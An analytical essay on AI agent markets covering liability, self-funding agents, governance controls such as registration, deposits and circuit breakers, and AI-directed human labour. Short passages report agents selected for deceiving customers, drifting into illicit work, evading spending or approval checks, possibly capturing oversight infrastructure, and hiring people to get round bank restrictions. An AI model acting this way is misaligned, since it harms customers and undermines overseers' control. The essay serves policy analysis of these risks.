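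Courts have started to hold companies liable for what their AI systems say. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own promises, and lost. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for statements in its AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that companies able to blame their software would have a strong reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI, which would be cheaper and would absolve the companies of mistakes. They accept that strict liability could make many current uses of agents unprofitable, and they are content with that. However, Air Canada and Google are large, easy to identify and able to pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that federal AI legislation is moving slowly in the United States, so in the near term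 people who suffer harm will mostly have to sue under existing laws.

Some harm has no single cause that a court could identify. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) opens with a fictional disaster set in July 2028. After a minor bug at a large internet provider, companies' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud firms mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out. Some companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' agents impose blackouts. Each agent does roughly what its owner wanted. A supplier deciding how much to spend on safety would reasonably expect almost no liability for such an event. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal the problem because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, a system can work as intended on its own and still contribute to serious harm across a network.

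### Free models and cheap entry

The two-thirds threshold matters more when new agents can join the market at almost no cost. In a market with 80 safe ticket agents and 20 unsafe ones, the unsafe agents make $68 each at $88 a sale, which attracts imitators. If 20 more unsafe agents join, the safe share falls to exactly two thirds. One more brings it just below the threshold, and all 80 safe agents then sell at a loss.

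Free models make it cheap to become one of the imitators. Schneier's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) points to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that rivals American ones and that anyone can download. A company can refuse requests and cut off users when a model runs on its own servers, but nobody can do this to someone running a downloaded copy. Schneier thinks American companies lead by a few months at most, and he calls it futile to impose export controls, mandatory kill switches or limits on who may use a model. The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal* reports that Meta, an American company, also released an open version of Muse Glimmer, its most powerful model, in August 2026.

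Schneier's argument is mainly about hacking, in which attackers do not need anyone's permission. A ticket agent needs customers, a way to take payments and somewhere to advertise, and somebody can turn it away at each of these points. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, calls such points gates and argues that the risk depends on which of them are open at the same time. An agent that can only make payments is fairly easy to contain, but its access to payments matters far more if it can also find paid work and buy large amounts of computing. Free models do not open these gates by themselves. However, different companies and governments control different gates, so the collective action problem that Tomašev and colleagues describe arises here too.

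When buyers can judge quality and suppliers pay for the damage they do, cheap entry is harmless and often useful, because newcomers just lower prices.

### Agents that pay for themselves

Most agents stop when their operator stops paying for them. A self-funding agent earns enough to cover its own computing, so it can keep running after the operator loses interest or disappears. Qu and colleagues define break-even as the point where an agent's expected revenue covers its spending on model use, tools, storage, payment fees and failed attempts. Breaking even does not by itself make an agent hard to stop, because an agent on one rented machine ends when the hosting company switches the machine off. A population of agents persists only if new copies appear faster than people remove the old ones.

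These two conditions combine into one rule. If an agent has a surplus of s dollars a day after its running costs, and setting up a copy costs K dollars, it can pay for s/K copies a day. The population grows only if

s / K > d

where d is the daily rate of removal, the share of agents that somebody shuts down each day. Say an agent earns $30 a day and spends $24 on running costs, about the dollar an hour that the developer MiniMax reports for one of its models. It has $6 left. If a copy costs $120, the agent can pay for a new one every 20 days, a rate of 5% a day. With a removal rate of 3%, the population grows by 2% a day and doubles in five weeks. With a removal rate of 8%, it halves in just over three weeks.

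The example shows that the margin for growth can be narrow. Removing 6% of the agents a day would be enough to shrink this population. A little competition would also stop its growth. If the agents' earnings fall from $30 to $27.60 a day, the surplus falls to $3.60 and a copy takes 33 days to pay for.

Several readers of *The Agentic Clusterfuck* objected in the comments that profits will shrink quickly if everyone launches money-making agents. One commenter added that large firms get computing, storage and electricity more cheaply, so a firm can always start another worker for less than a lone agent pays to keep running. By the same argument, turning to crime wouldn't help lone agents, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies have similar advantages on a smaller scale.

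Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or some of the time, and that costs are falling. They concede that the economics may delay self-funding agents, and they offer little evidence that any can last. One person reported that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Most agents that hold their own money depend on issuing novelty cryptocurrencies. Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agents completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but that result predates most of the growth in time horizons that METR has measured.

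Self-funding matters most for liability, because higher damages make no difference when an agent has no operator to sue. Qu and colleagues doubt that legal risk would deter people who release such agents out of curiosity, ideology or malice. They also expect that builders who want a profit will at first keep a share of what their agents earn, which would give victims someone to sue. If the commenters are right about costs, most unsafe agents will have owners of this kind. But the right to sue is of little use to a visitor whose card details have been stolen if the owner can't be found.

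### Selection without anyone intending it

Harmful agents can spread even if nobody wants them to. Hammond and colleagues compare the process to natural selection, because developers, users and regulators choose which agents to use, ban or copy. A company might test twenty versions of a sales agent and keep the one that sells most. If that version sells most because it misleads customers about refunds, the company has selected for deception by looking only at sales. Hammond and colleagues think the danger is greatest when agents compete to be chosen and one agent's gain is another's loss. The process can also run much faster than in nature, since a developer can alter an agent and copy the change everywhere at once.

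Among self-funding agents, unsafe ones can spread without anyone looking at the sales figure. Suppose two types of agent both cost $120 to copy and face a removal rate of 3% a day. The careful type has a surplus of $6 a day, so it copies itself at 5% a day. The other type ignores rules that cost it money, so it has a surplus of $7.20 and copies itself at 6% a day. If it starts as one agent in a hundred, it makes up half the population after a little more than fifteen months. A single agent could also start breaking rules over time. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying only to keep up its revenue may discover that illicit work pays better, even if its developer meant no harm. They expect training in legal and ethical limits to make this less likely but not to rule it out.

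Selection favours whichever type has the larger difference between s/K and d, which is not always the harmful type. If people remove the rule-breakers at 5% a day and the careful agents at 3%, the careful ones grow twice as fast. The underlying model may also matter. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Hammond and colleagues describe, agents played a repeated cooperation game and successful strategies passed to the next generation. Groups running on Claude kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined. These models are now old, but they responded differently to the same pressure.

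### Which conditions are necessary

Unsafe agents can crowd out safe ones only if they are cheaper to supply and either buyers cannot see quality or the harm falls on outsiders and the supplier does not pay for it. Either of these last two conditions is enough when unsafe agents are cheaper. The ticket market in which half the agents are safe collapses even without newcomers, and the insecure ticket agent wins even though the organiser knows everything about it. If neither condition holds, a safe supplier can sell at $80 to a buyer who values its agent at $100, however many unsafe agents are on offer.

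Unsafe agents can crowd out safe ones without cheap entry or self-funding, but both make the outcome worse. Some markets that would otherwise stay above the threshold fall below it when entry is cheap. Cheap entry also makes banning a bad supplier less useful, since a replacement costs little. Self-funding can leave victims with nobody to sue, and it keeps agents running after their operators have stopped paying.

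Self-funding agents can also do harm without competing with safe ones for customers, for example by committing fraud. The flood of scams in *The Agentic Clusterfuck* is mostly of this kind. Some commenters hoped that legitimate automated businesses would use up the easy ways to make money online, but another pointed out that these businesses would leave criminal opportunities untouched. A flood of scams would also hurt honest suppliers indirectly. If buyers come to believe that half the ticket agents are unsafe, they will offer $70 and the safe suppliers will leave, even if the true share is much lower.

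### Would customers not simply leave?

Firms have a reason to behave because customers abandon a supplier whose agents harm them. There is some evidence for this. The Economist reported in August 2026 that agents that lie, cheat and steal were putting off the businesses meant to adopt them. Jared Sine of GoDaddy, which sells help with the problem, said that a company that gets "snake-bitten once" would never go back. Investors are also backing firms that sell checks and safeguards, including Scaled Cognition, which has raised $100 million to reduce errors plausible enough for people to miss. In 2007, a reader of *A Security Market for Lemons* argued that a software company, unlike someone selling a single used car, cares about its reputation because it wants customers to buy the next version.

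Mittal estimates when reputation is strong enough. A supplier that overstates its reliability stands to lose roughly

p × g × δ / (1 − δ)

where g is the extra income it gets in each period from being thought reliable, p the chance in each period that someone catches it, and δ the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.95 and p is 10%, the expected loss is 1.9 times the gain from one period of cheating, so honesty pays. If p is 2%, the loss is only 0.38 times the gain and cheating pays. Confident errors that nobody notices keep p low. A supplier that can drop its name and return under a new one loses almost nothing even when someone does catch it.

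The reaction that The Economist describes also hurts safe suppliers, because a company that avoids all agents after one bad experience stops buying from them too. This is how adverse selection works. The threat of losing customers favours safety only if customers leave for a better supplier, so they need to know which one is better. The new firms that test agents, verify their identities and monitor them suggest that large companies will pay to find out, which is a good reason to doubt that hidden quality will ruin the markets in which those companies buy. But a furniture association looking for a $100 ticket agent cannot spend much on checking it.

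The threat of losing customers is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, and the gym user had nothing to complain about. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* acknowledges that people whose agents book the wrong flights will be more careful next time. In a cascade, however, the user's own agent may have worked perfectly. The same article observes that most reports on the risks of agents come from consultancies and cloud companies, which write about the dangers organisations will pay to avoid. A company will pay to protect itself from other people's agents, but strangers can rarely make it pay for safeguards against its own agents unless a court or regulator backs them.

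## The case that agent markets can be kept in order

People harmed by someone else's agent often get nothing, because finding the company responsible, proving the harm and arguing over compensation usually costs more than each of them lost. People who think agent markets can be kept in order argue that agents will lower these costs. They accept that some agents will do harm, but think it will become much easier to make whoever runs them pay.

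The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who studied transaction costs: the costs of finding the other party, agreeing on terms and making sure that everyone keeps to them. If these costs were low, a factory and its neighbour could settle a dispute over smoke themselves, without the state deciding how much smoke to allow. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that agents can do this work at very low cost. An agent also gives up no free time to negotiate, so it can start negotiating a summer rental eighteen months ahead, with many landlords at once. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also expects agents to find other parties, negotiate with them and verify agreements on people's behalf. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall.

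### Bargaining over a saw

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, is more confident. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, written in a personal capacity, Krier imagines everyone having a personal agent that stores their preferences, such as tolerating loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.

Suppose running a saw at home on Saturday evening is worth $70 to a furniture maker. The three households next door would accept the noise for $10, $15 and $20, or $45 in all. If they have a right to quiet, the maker can pay them $45 and come out $25 ahead. But if arranging this takes an evening of knocking on doors, the maker may not bother, and everyone misses a deal that would have suited them. Agents could arrange it for a few cents. They would also find out when no deal is possible. If the third household has a newborn baby and wants $50, the total is $75, which is more than using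 the saw is worth to the maker, so it stays off.

If the law gives the maker a right to make noise instead, the neighbours have to buy their quiet. Without the baby they would pay at most $45, so the saw runs. With the baby they would pay up to $75, so the maker takes the money and stops. The saw runs or stops in the same cases under either law, but the payments go in opposite directions. Krier therefore regards the starting right as a constitutional choice, which existing law and democratic politics should settle. The starting right can also change the outcome, because a household short of money may sell its quiet cheaply, and people often ask far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it.

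One household could also hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which each household privately enters its minimum, the software makes the maker a single offer, and everyone receives the same payment. The household with the highest minimum can still gain by exaggerating, although Krier argues that exaggerating only risks losing the deal. All three households will accept $20 each, which costs the maker $60. If the third household enters $23 instead, each gets $23, and the maker still agrees because the total of $69 is below its limit of $70. At $24 the deal fails. Krier also suggests charging a recurring fee on whatever price a household claims, which makes bluffing expensive.

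If bargaining takes agents little effort, it could help with harm to outsiders. Visitors to the furniture fair could have their agents withhold card details from the ticket agent unless its supplier promises to compensate them for theft. The supplier would then face the cost of weak security before any theft happened. But the visitors' agents would have to recognise weak security, so hidden quality would still be a problem.

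Early trials suggest that agents are imperfect representatives. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In Project Swap, agents traded books for 201 people, who ended up with a score of 0.55 on their own rankings when 0.89 was attainable. About 85% of the shortfall arose because the agents didn't know precisely what people wanted. In Project Deal, Anthropic's Haiku model sold a bike for $38, and the more capable Opus sold the same bike for $65. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. A household with a weaker agent might therefore accept too little money for putting up with noise and never notice. Krier proposes vouchers that would give poorer people an agent, much as courts provide public defenders, but a basic agent could still lose to a better one.

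Krier also accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen, and that contracts need courts to enforce them. In this vision, the state guarantees the framework, including bans on risks too large to price, but stops planning the details.

### A design in four layers

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for such a framework. All five writers, including Krier, work at Google DeepMind. They mainly worry that a network of agents with modest abilities could become as capable as one very powerful system without anyone noticing, but most of their controls would also work against ordinary fraud. They arrange these controls in four layers: the rules of the market, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring while the market runs, and outside law and insurance.

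Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one unsafe agent in five, and the misses are independent, about one in 600 gets past all of them. But if all four layers miss the same agents, one in five still gets through. Tomašev and colleagues state this condition and acknowledge that many of their measures still need developing.

### Identity and registration

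Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent to have an unforgeable identifier, linked to a verified legal owner, before it could enter a market. Any agent it created would be linked to the same owner. Hadfield and Koh observe that states had to build human identity too. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames so it could tax people, and companies today have to register before they can sue or be sued.

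Registration makes it harder to enter the market, because a banned owner cannot return under a new identity. It also keeps someone accountable for an agent that pays its own bills. But registration alone is not evidence of an agent's quality.

A register of agents also has to count their owners. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, reports that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shahidi and colleagues discuss proof of personhood, which gives each human a single identity. The World Foundation does this by scanning people's irises, but such a system needs mass adoption to make much difference.

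Cancelling an identity is also difficult, because without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Existing systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

### Tests and track records

Testing agents before they enter a market helps buyers who can't judge an agent's quality themselves. Under Tomašev and colleagues' plan, an agent would have to resist manipulation and stop when an authorised overseer told it to in order to be certified, and its supplier would have to renew the certificate as the tests improved. They want certified agents to command a higher price. In the ticket market, where a safe agent costs $80 to supply and is worth $100 to the organiser, a certificate that buyers trust pays for itself if it costs less than $20 a sale.

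Hadfield and Koh suggest something like professional licensing, with special training for agents that work in law or finance. They also see an obstacle that other regulators do not face, because evaluating a leading AI model requires access to data and training procedures that companies keep secret. A car regulator, by contrast, can run crash tests without visiting the factory.

Tests have limits even with that access. Reid and colleagues point out that a test can prove that an agent has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, especially if its operator wants to hide the ability. Results also go out of date, because a booking agent that passes against a handful of rivals may, six months later, compete with dozens that use different tactics.

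A reputation system records how agents behave in real jobs, so it can reveal hidden problems with quality that the tests missed. It also makes cheating less profitable by raising the chance that someone notices. Krier expects users to identify and abandon bad agents quickly, which would require records of this kind. Hadfield and Koh ask how long the records should last. Blacklisting an agent forever for one accidental breach seems harsh, and deleting old records can help because buyers may otherwise concentrate on a few agents with long histories. But agents that can falsify their own records may destroy the system. In a model Hadfield and Koh cite, cooperation always collapses when such players are long-lived, but sometimes survives when their lifespans are of medium length.

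Fake identities are a more immediate problem. One operator can register four agents and have three of them praise the fourth. Language models that summarise reports about other agents also tend to give praise too much weight. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that solved both problems.

### Deposits, liability and insurance

With escrow, a third party holds the customer's payment until the supplier has done the work. A deposit goes further, because the supplier puts up its own money and loses it if its agent does harm. Tomašev and colleagues would require a deposit before an agent takes on high-stakes work, and would have an independent AI overseer decide whether the agent had been malicious or negligent.

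Deposits solve the problem of the ticket supplier that has only $1,500 and could never pay $6,000 in damages. If it has to deposit $6,000 first, a 1% chance of harm costs it $60 on average, which wipes out what it saved by neglecting security. Deposits also work on a self-funding agent with no owner, since the money is already there. But a deposit can be too small. A supplier that serves a hundred fairs with the same software has the same flaw at all of them, and if thieves exploit it everywhere, a single $6,000 deposit covers only $60 in damages per fair. People will also try to manipulate the overseer.

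Hadfield and Koh describe two ways for the law to hold somebody responsible. One is to register each agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. But courts seldom make people pay for harm that they could not foresee or prevent, and under ordinary agency law an employer answers only for acts within the agent's authority. The limits of that authority are hard to know when the instruction is "make $1 million". The other is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a company. The agent would need assets that a court could seize, so this route also depends on money set aside in advance. European lawmakers have chosen to extend existing law, with a 2024 directive that applies strict product liability, which does not depend on fault, to software and its later updates.

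Insurance replaces the risk of a rare, large loss with a regular premium. If an accident would cause $6,000 in damages, cover for an agent with a 1% chance of causing one costs at least $60, and cover for an agent with a 0.1% chance costs at least $6. This gives even a supplier with little money a reason to be careful, provided that the exhibition hall or marketplace demands proof of cover. Tomašev and colleagues also want insurers to refuse to cover agents without adequate controls, which would keep those agents out of markets that require cover. However, insurance works best when accidents are independent. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so one flaw could lead to claims on thousands of policies in the same week.

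### Payments and separate markets

Most of the controls that companies had put into service by 2026 were in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January, for Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards. The shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank can each see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems at about the same time.

A payment company can refuse to serve unregistered agents, which makes it harder to enter the market. It can also freeze the accounts of harmful agents, which makes it harder for self-funding agents to multiply.

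Payment systems can also charge fees that discourage agents from flooding markets with messages. Shahidi and colleagues describe employers who receive so many AI-written applications that they find it harder to choose a candidate. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now lets site owners charge agents for crawling their pages, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents. At one cent each, a million offers would cost a bot $10,000, while a person buying one ticket would barely notice the fee.

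Spending limits work only if the agent checks them at the right moment. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 and then realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above $10,000. A second check before payment would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have let the company cancel.

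Separate markets with limited links to the rest of the economy do the most to protect outsiders. In Tomašev and colleagues' version, agents get outside data through approved gateways, and a person approves payments or messages that leave the market. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, slow or stop trading when activity jumps. Their exact triggers stay secret so that agents cannot operate just below them. These controls could contain cascades, which liability does little to prevent. But agents are useful because they affect the outside world, and any link that lets them do so can also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They also expect that agents could send people more approval requests than anyone could properly review.

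### How far the controls reach

Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by how much governance their agents share. Where one organisation runs every agent, it can apply any controls it chooses. Where several organisations use a common platform or contract, the platform can require identity checks, joint tests and shared logs. In open environments, where agents interact with unknown parties on the internet, nobody can impose such requirements, and a firm can control only its own side.

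The firms consulted in mid-2026 mostly stayed away from open environments. They used agents internally, where staff could check the results, or gave customer-facing agents narrow jobs such as answering standard questions. Few had deliberately connected agents to one another. Much of the order in agent markets so far therefore comes from firms' caution. That caution could weaken as agents improve and competitors take more risks.

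Open environments lack the most basic part of the plan, which is identity credentials for agents. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this with website security before Let's Encrypt, a free service that made encrypted connections close to universal. They think a standards body with government funding might do the same for agent credentials, but none has taken this on. Also, no one can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that tried would have legal protection.

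### Open models, captured certifiers and large incumbents

Critics object that anyone can run a downloaded model outside all these controls. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents but have little reason to issue them to agents that other people run. The reply is that such agents still have to get through the gates Donnat describes, since they need customers and a way to collect money. This is a good answer for agents that sell services openly, but a weaker one for agents that pretend to be people. Shahidi and colleagues note that capable agents can imitate human browsing, and that a person can log in and then hand the session to an agent. Mastercard's label helps only when the agent uses Mastercard's system for agents. A criminal can also send fraudulent emails without joining any market.

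Certifiers and registrars are also attractive targets for corruption. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central infrastructure and disable it or turn it against others. One answer is the "regulatory market" Hadfield has proposed elsewhere, in which governments license competing private inspectors. Competition could make the inspectors efficient, but also lenient if suppliers choose who inspects them. Insurers have a better incentive to judge agents accurately, since they pay when they misjudge one.

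The way checkers are paid also matters in Chen and colleagues' simulation of prediction markets. Traders bet on events, and a monitor supplies evidence about what happened. When the market paid the monitor for each report, the monitor flooded the record with repeats, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. An inspector paid for each certificate might cause similar trouble.

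Rules can also protect large firms from smaller competitors. If a safety test costs $50,000, a supplier with 100,000 customers pays 50 cents per customer, while a supplier with 100 customers pays $500. Deposits and insurance have a similar effect. Shahidi and colleagues worry that regulation could entrench the incumbents and leave consumers with agents that favour the platform that supplies them. They want rules that keep essential infrastructure open and make systems work together. Tomašev and colleagues would adjust reporting duties to a firm's size and limit how much power any one group of agents can gather. These measures would reduce the advantage of size, but they require a regulator willing to act against the companies that control access to the markets.

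### How much trade has to pass through a gate

Nearly every institution in the plan needs an organization that can turn an agent away, such as a card network, marketplace, hosting company or exhibition hall. The case therefore depends on enough trade passing through these organizations.

How much control is enough depends on how profitable the unsafe agents are. The self-funding agent in the earlier example earns $30 a day and spends $24. If a fifth of its income comes through marketplaces and card networks that shut it out, it no longer makes a profit unless it can replace that income elsewhere. An agent with the same costs that earns $60 a day would have to lose 60% of its income to stop making a profit. Partial control could therefore be enough in crowded trades with thin margins, but a highly profitable fraud could continue despite it.

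In late 2026, agents could earn little legitimate income from other agents outside the card networks. The $3.7 million that agents paid over blockchains in the third quarter would cover the running costs of about 1,700 agents for the quarter, at $24 a day each. The $3.7 million excludes what people pay such agents directly and anything the agents steal.

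## The case that AI systems will direct and hire people

The agents in these markets mostly sell services to people, but on the path of AI-directed labour, agents hire people. The case for this path begins with the fact that software is easier to reproduce than machines. A company can copy a program that plans trade fairs as often as it likes, but each machine that puts up the stands has to be built in a factory. If AI becomes good at planning long before there are enough capable robots, there will be a period in which AI systems plan and people carry out the plans.

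*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) treats this period as the first of three stages in a forecast of how fast the physical economy could grow once machines can build more machines. Robot factories run without people in the second stage, and atomic-scale machines do the building in the third. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They call the text a rough research note, shared to get feedback, and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

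### Why planning comes before lifting

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over thinking before physical work, partly because there is more material to learn it from. Office work leaves behind documents and meeting notes, while data on how people do physical tasks is expensive to collect. Thinking also doesn't require handling objects that can jam or spill. Once a company has trained a powerful AI, it can run millions of copies at once, but if engineers perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow, factories would need years to make millions of them.

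An AI needs little equipment to direct people. A stand builder at the furniture fair could wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow the work and suggest the next step. Recordings from many sites would show which methods are fastest, and an AI following every builder at once could rearrange the schedule when a delivery was late. This requires better software but not better robots, so Davidson and Hadshar think it could spread quickly, depending on regulation and how readily people adapt.

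AI 2027, a fictional scenario of very rapid AI progress, describes a more extreme case. A superintelligent system runs the construction of new factories in special economic zones and gives workers detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. High pay attracts people who have lost their jobs elsewhere. Many of the factories they build make robots that will help end the need for their work.

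### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from better-guided workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms, and a twofold gain from more people in manual work, then round the product of 12 to about 10. They treat this as a one-time gain, because people can only work so efficiently.

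For the first factor, they note that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. They also cite a study of mostly manual jobs in which a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the average, roughly the best in 740, produces 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9. An AI that brought everyone up to that level would therefore multiply output per worker by 1.6 to 1.9, and it might coach people to outperform today's best workers.

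However, the best builders are fast partly because of their strength, stamina and practised hands, which advice through an earpiece cannot supply. Hourly pay also varies with region and trade. The evidence on how much workers differ in productivity is inconsistent. Elsewhere in the same note, Davidson and Hadshar cite research in which workers three standard deviations above average are 25 times as productive as the median worker.

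Experiments with AI advice give the first factor some support, though they come from desk work. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), real-time suggestions from a chatbot helped new customer-support staff work more like the top performers. But in another field experiment, with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, skilled agents gained the most when the AI found the leads and people did the persuading. So AI narrows the gap between workers when it guides them through the difficult part of a job, but can widen it when it only does the easy part.

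The threefold gain from better-run firms comes from studies of how much productivity differs between firms. A firm two standard deviations above the average is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two standard deviations because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning, but without advanced robots it would do much less for the firm's buildings and machines. This precaution is sensible but may not be enough, since equipment could also explain part of the lead at two standard deviations. Multiplying this factor by the first one also counts some of the same gain twice, since a well-run firm is productive partly because it hires good workers and trains them.

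The last factor has the least behind it. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that people whose thinking is no longer worth paying for will move into physical work, and that this "could easily be another 2X". They cite no study for it. Twice as many workers with the same machines would not make twice as much. In the standard textbook model, output grows with the number of workers raised to a power of about 0.6, so doubling the workforce multiplies output by

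2^0.6 ≈ 1.5

The consultancy Oxford Economics also thinks it improbable that AI will leave masses of people competing for low-skilled jobs (*Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions*, 2026). That would require AI to bring huge productivity gains and mainly to replace workers instead of helping them. This is a good objection to anyone who expects people to move into manual work soon, but a weak one to Davidson and Hadshar, who assume an AI that does both.

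The low end of each range, with 1.5 for the extra workers, gives 1.5 × 1.7 × 1.5, or a little less than a fourfold rise. The high end gives 2 × 3.7 × 2, or nearly fifteenfold. Removing the overlap would lower both figures. Even a fourfold rise would equal 47 years of growth at 3% a year. A single firm needs a far smaller gain to let an AI direct its staff. If AI scheduling let the same ten builders put up twelve stands instead of ten, many firms would use it.

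### How a super-agent would hand out the work

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a procedure for delegation in which either side can be a person or an agent. No existing system does everything the procedure calls for.

A super-agent in charge of the furniture fair would first split the job into parts. Tomašev and colleagues propose that it keep splitting until someone can check each part precisely, a method they call contract-first decomposition. An instruction to make the entrance welcoming is too vague to check, so the super-agent might instead ask for twelve plants, each at least a metre tall, beside the main door by 8 a.m. That is easy to check, but the plants may not make the entrance more welcoming to visitors.

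Next, the super-agent decides who should do each part. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of a task that bear on this. The most important one here is verifiability, meaning how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. When checking is easy, the super-agent can give the task to a stranger, but otherwise it needs someone it already trusts, or expensive supervision. Reversibility matters because a wrong email draft costs nothing and a sent one may cost a customer. The super-agent also has to consider how serious a failure would be, how much private information the worker would need, and how far success is a matter of taste. The other properties are complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources required, and legal or ethical limits. For the fair, the choices might look like this:

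| Part of the job | How easy it is to check | Whether a mistake can be undone | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up ticket sales | Exact, from the payment records | Yes | A software tool |
| Answer exhibitors' routine questions | Fairly easy, by reading samples | Usually, with an apology | Another agent |
| Put up the stands | A photograph shows the layout but not a loose bolt | Only until the doors open | Stand builders |
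| Approve the wiring | Hard for anyone but an electrician | Not after a fire | A licensed electrician |
| Sign the hall contract | Easy | Only by paying a cancellation fee | The association's treasurer |

The super-agent then writes a specification for each part, covering the worker's responsibilities, what the worker may use, how often to report, and which certificates to show. Tomašev and colleagues would set prices by advertising tasks in a market where people and agents bid, rather than through one central register of workers, which they doubt would scale. The two sides could also negotiate in ordinary language before agreeing. A builder might point out that a two-storey stand takes two people, and the super-agent could hire a second builder before work began. The contract should also protect the worker, with compensation if the super-agent cancels and a right to renegotiate when circumstances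 change.

The super-agent can check only the result of the work, for example with a photograph of the finished stand, or follow the whole process, for example with a camera running all day. Following the process costs more and is more intrusive, so it makes most sense for long or dangerous jobs. The super-agent may be able to inspect a log of another agent's reasoning, but it can only ask a person for an explanation. If a builder fails to turn up, the super-agent can advertise the shift again. If a builder reports a smell of gas, it may be impossible to correct the problem later, so the super-agent should stop the work and call a human.

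Tomašev and colleagues would hold payment in escrow and treat the work as successful unless the super-agent objects within a fixed period. Objecting would require a deposit. A panel of human experts or AI agents would settle any dispute that software could not. These rules protect a builder from a super-agent that rejects good work to save money. But the worker would also have to put up money before starting, which is easy for a company's agent and hard for a steward on an hourly wage.

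*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents that act outside a chat window, found no general protocol that lets agents recruit, pay and check people across organisations, although RentAHuman offers these functions on its own site. An agent usually turns to a person for a missing fact, a password, an approval or one physical step, then continues by itself. The review calls this escalation, to distinguish it from giving a person a whole job.

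### When it pays to hire a person

When an agent could do a task itself, it should hire a person if

w + v < a

where w is the price the person charges, v is the cost of checking the person's work, and a is what it would cost the agent to get the same result alone, including the cost of its own mistakes.

For example, suppose the fair needs a fire-safety plan for an old hall. The agent can write one for $5 of computing, but there is a 4% chance of an error that would cost $10,000 to fix, so its expected cost is 5 + 0.04 × 10,000 = $405. A local expert who does not make such errors charges $250, and checking the expert's credentials costs $30. The total is $280, so the agent should hire the expert. If a newer model halves the chance of error, the agent's expected cost falls to $205, and it should write the plan itself. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about tasks with serious consequences,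 where the cost of closely supervising an AI can make a person cheaper.

When a task needs a body, a licence or a legal identity, the agent cannot do it at any price, so the comparison does not apply. The agent should then hire someone as long as w + v is less than the job is worth. Better AI lowers a in office work, so agents hire fewer people there. In physical work it mostly lowers v, because software that interprets photographs can check a stand for a few cents, and that makes more small jobs worth paying for. The rule implies that agents will mainly hire people to lift, install, inspect and sign, much as Davidson and Hadshar expect for the economy as a whole.

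Finding and briefing a worker also costs money. Five minutes of work at $24 an hour costs $2, but if each hire costs $3 to arrange, the task costs $5. Hiring one worker for an hour to do a dozen such tasks costs $27, or $2.25 per task. This gives super-agents a reason to offer shifts instead of single errands. Tomašev and colleagues likewise think that some tasks are too small to be worth delegating through a formal procedure.

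An agent can also get around its restrictions by hiring people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that an agent can buy physical presence, or access that depends on someone's identity. For example, a bank that refuses to let software open an account may still open one for a person the software has paid.

### Drivers, warehouse workers and reverse centaurs

Software already directs much human work. In ride-hailing and logistics, algorithmic management systems assign and order tasks, set performance targets, and enforce rules of behaviour. A ride-hailing app offers the driver a trip and calculates the fare. In many warehouses, a handheld scanner sends the worker to the next shelf and records how long the worker takes to get there. Tomašev and colleagues treat these systems as an early form of delegation from AI to people, and report that a growing body of research links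 them to worse jobs, stress and health risks.

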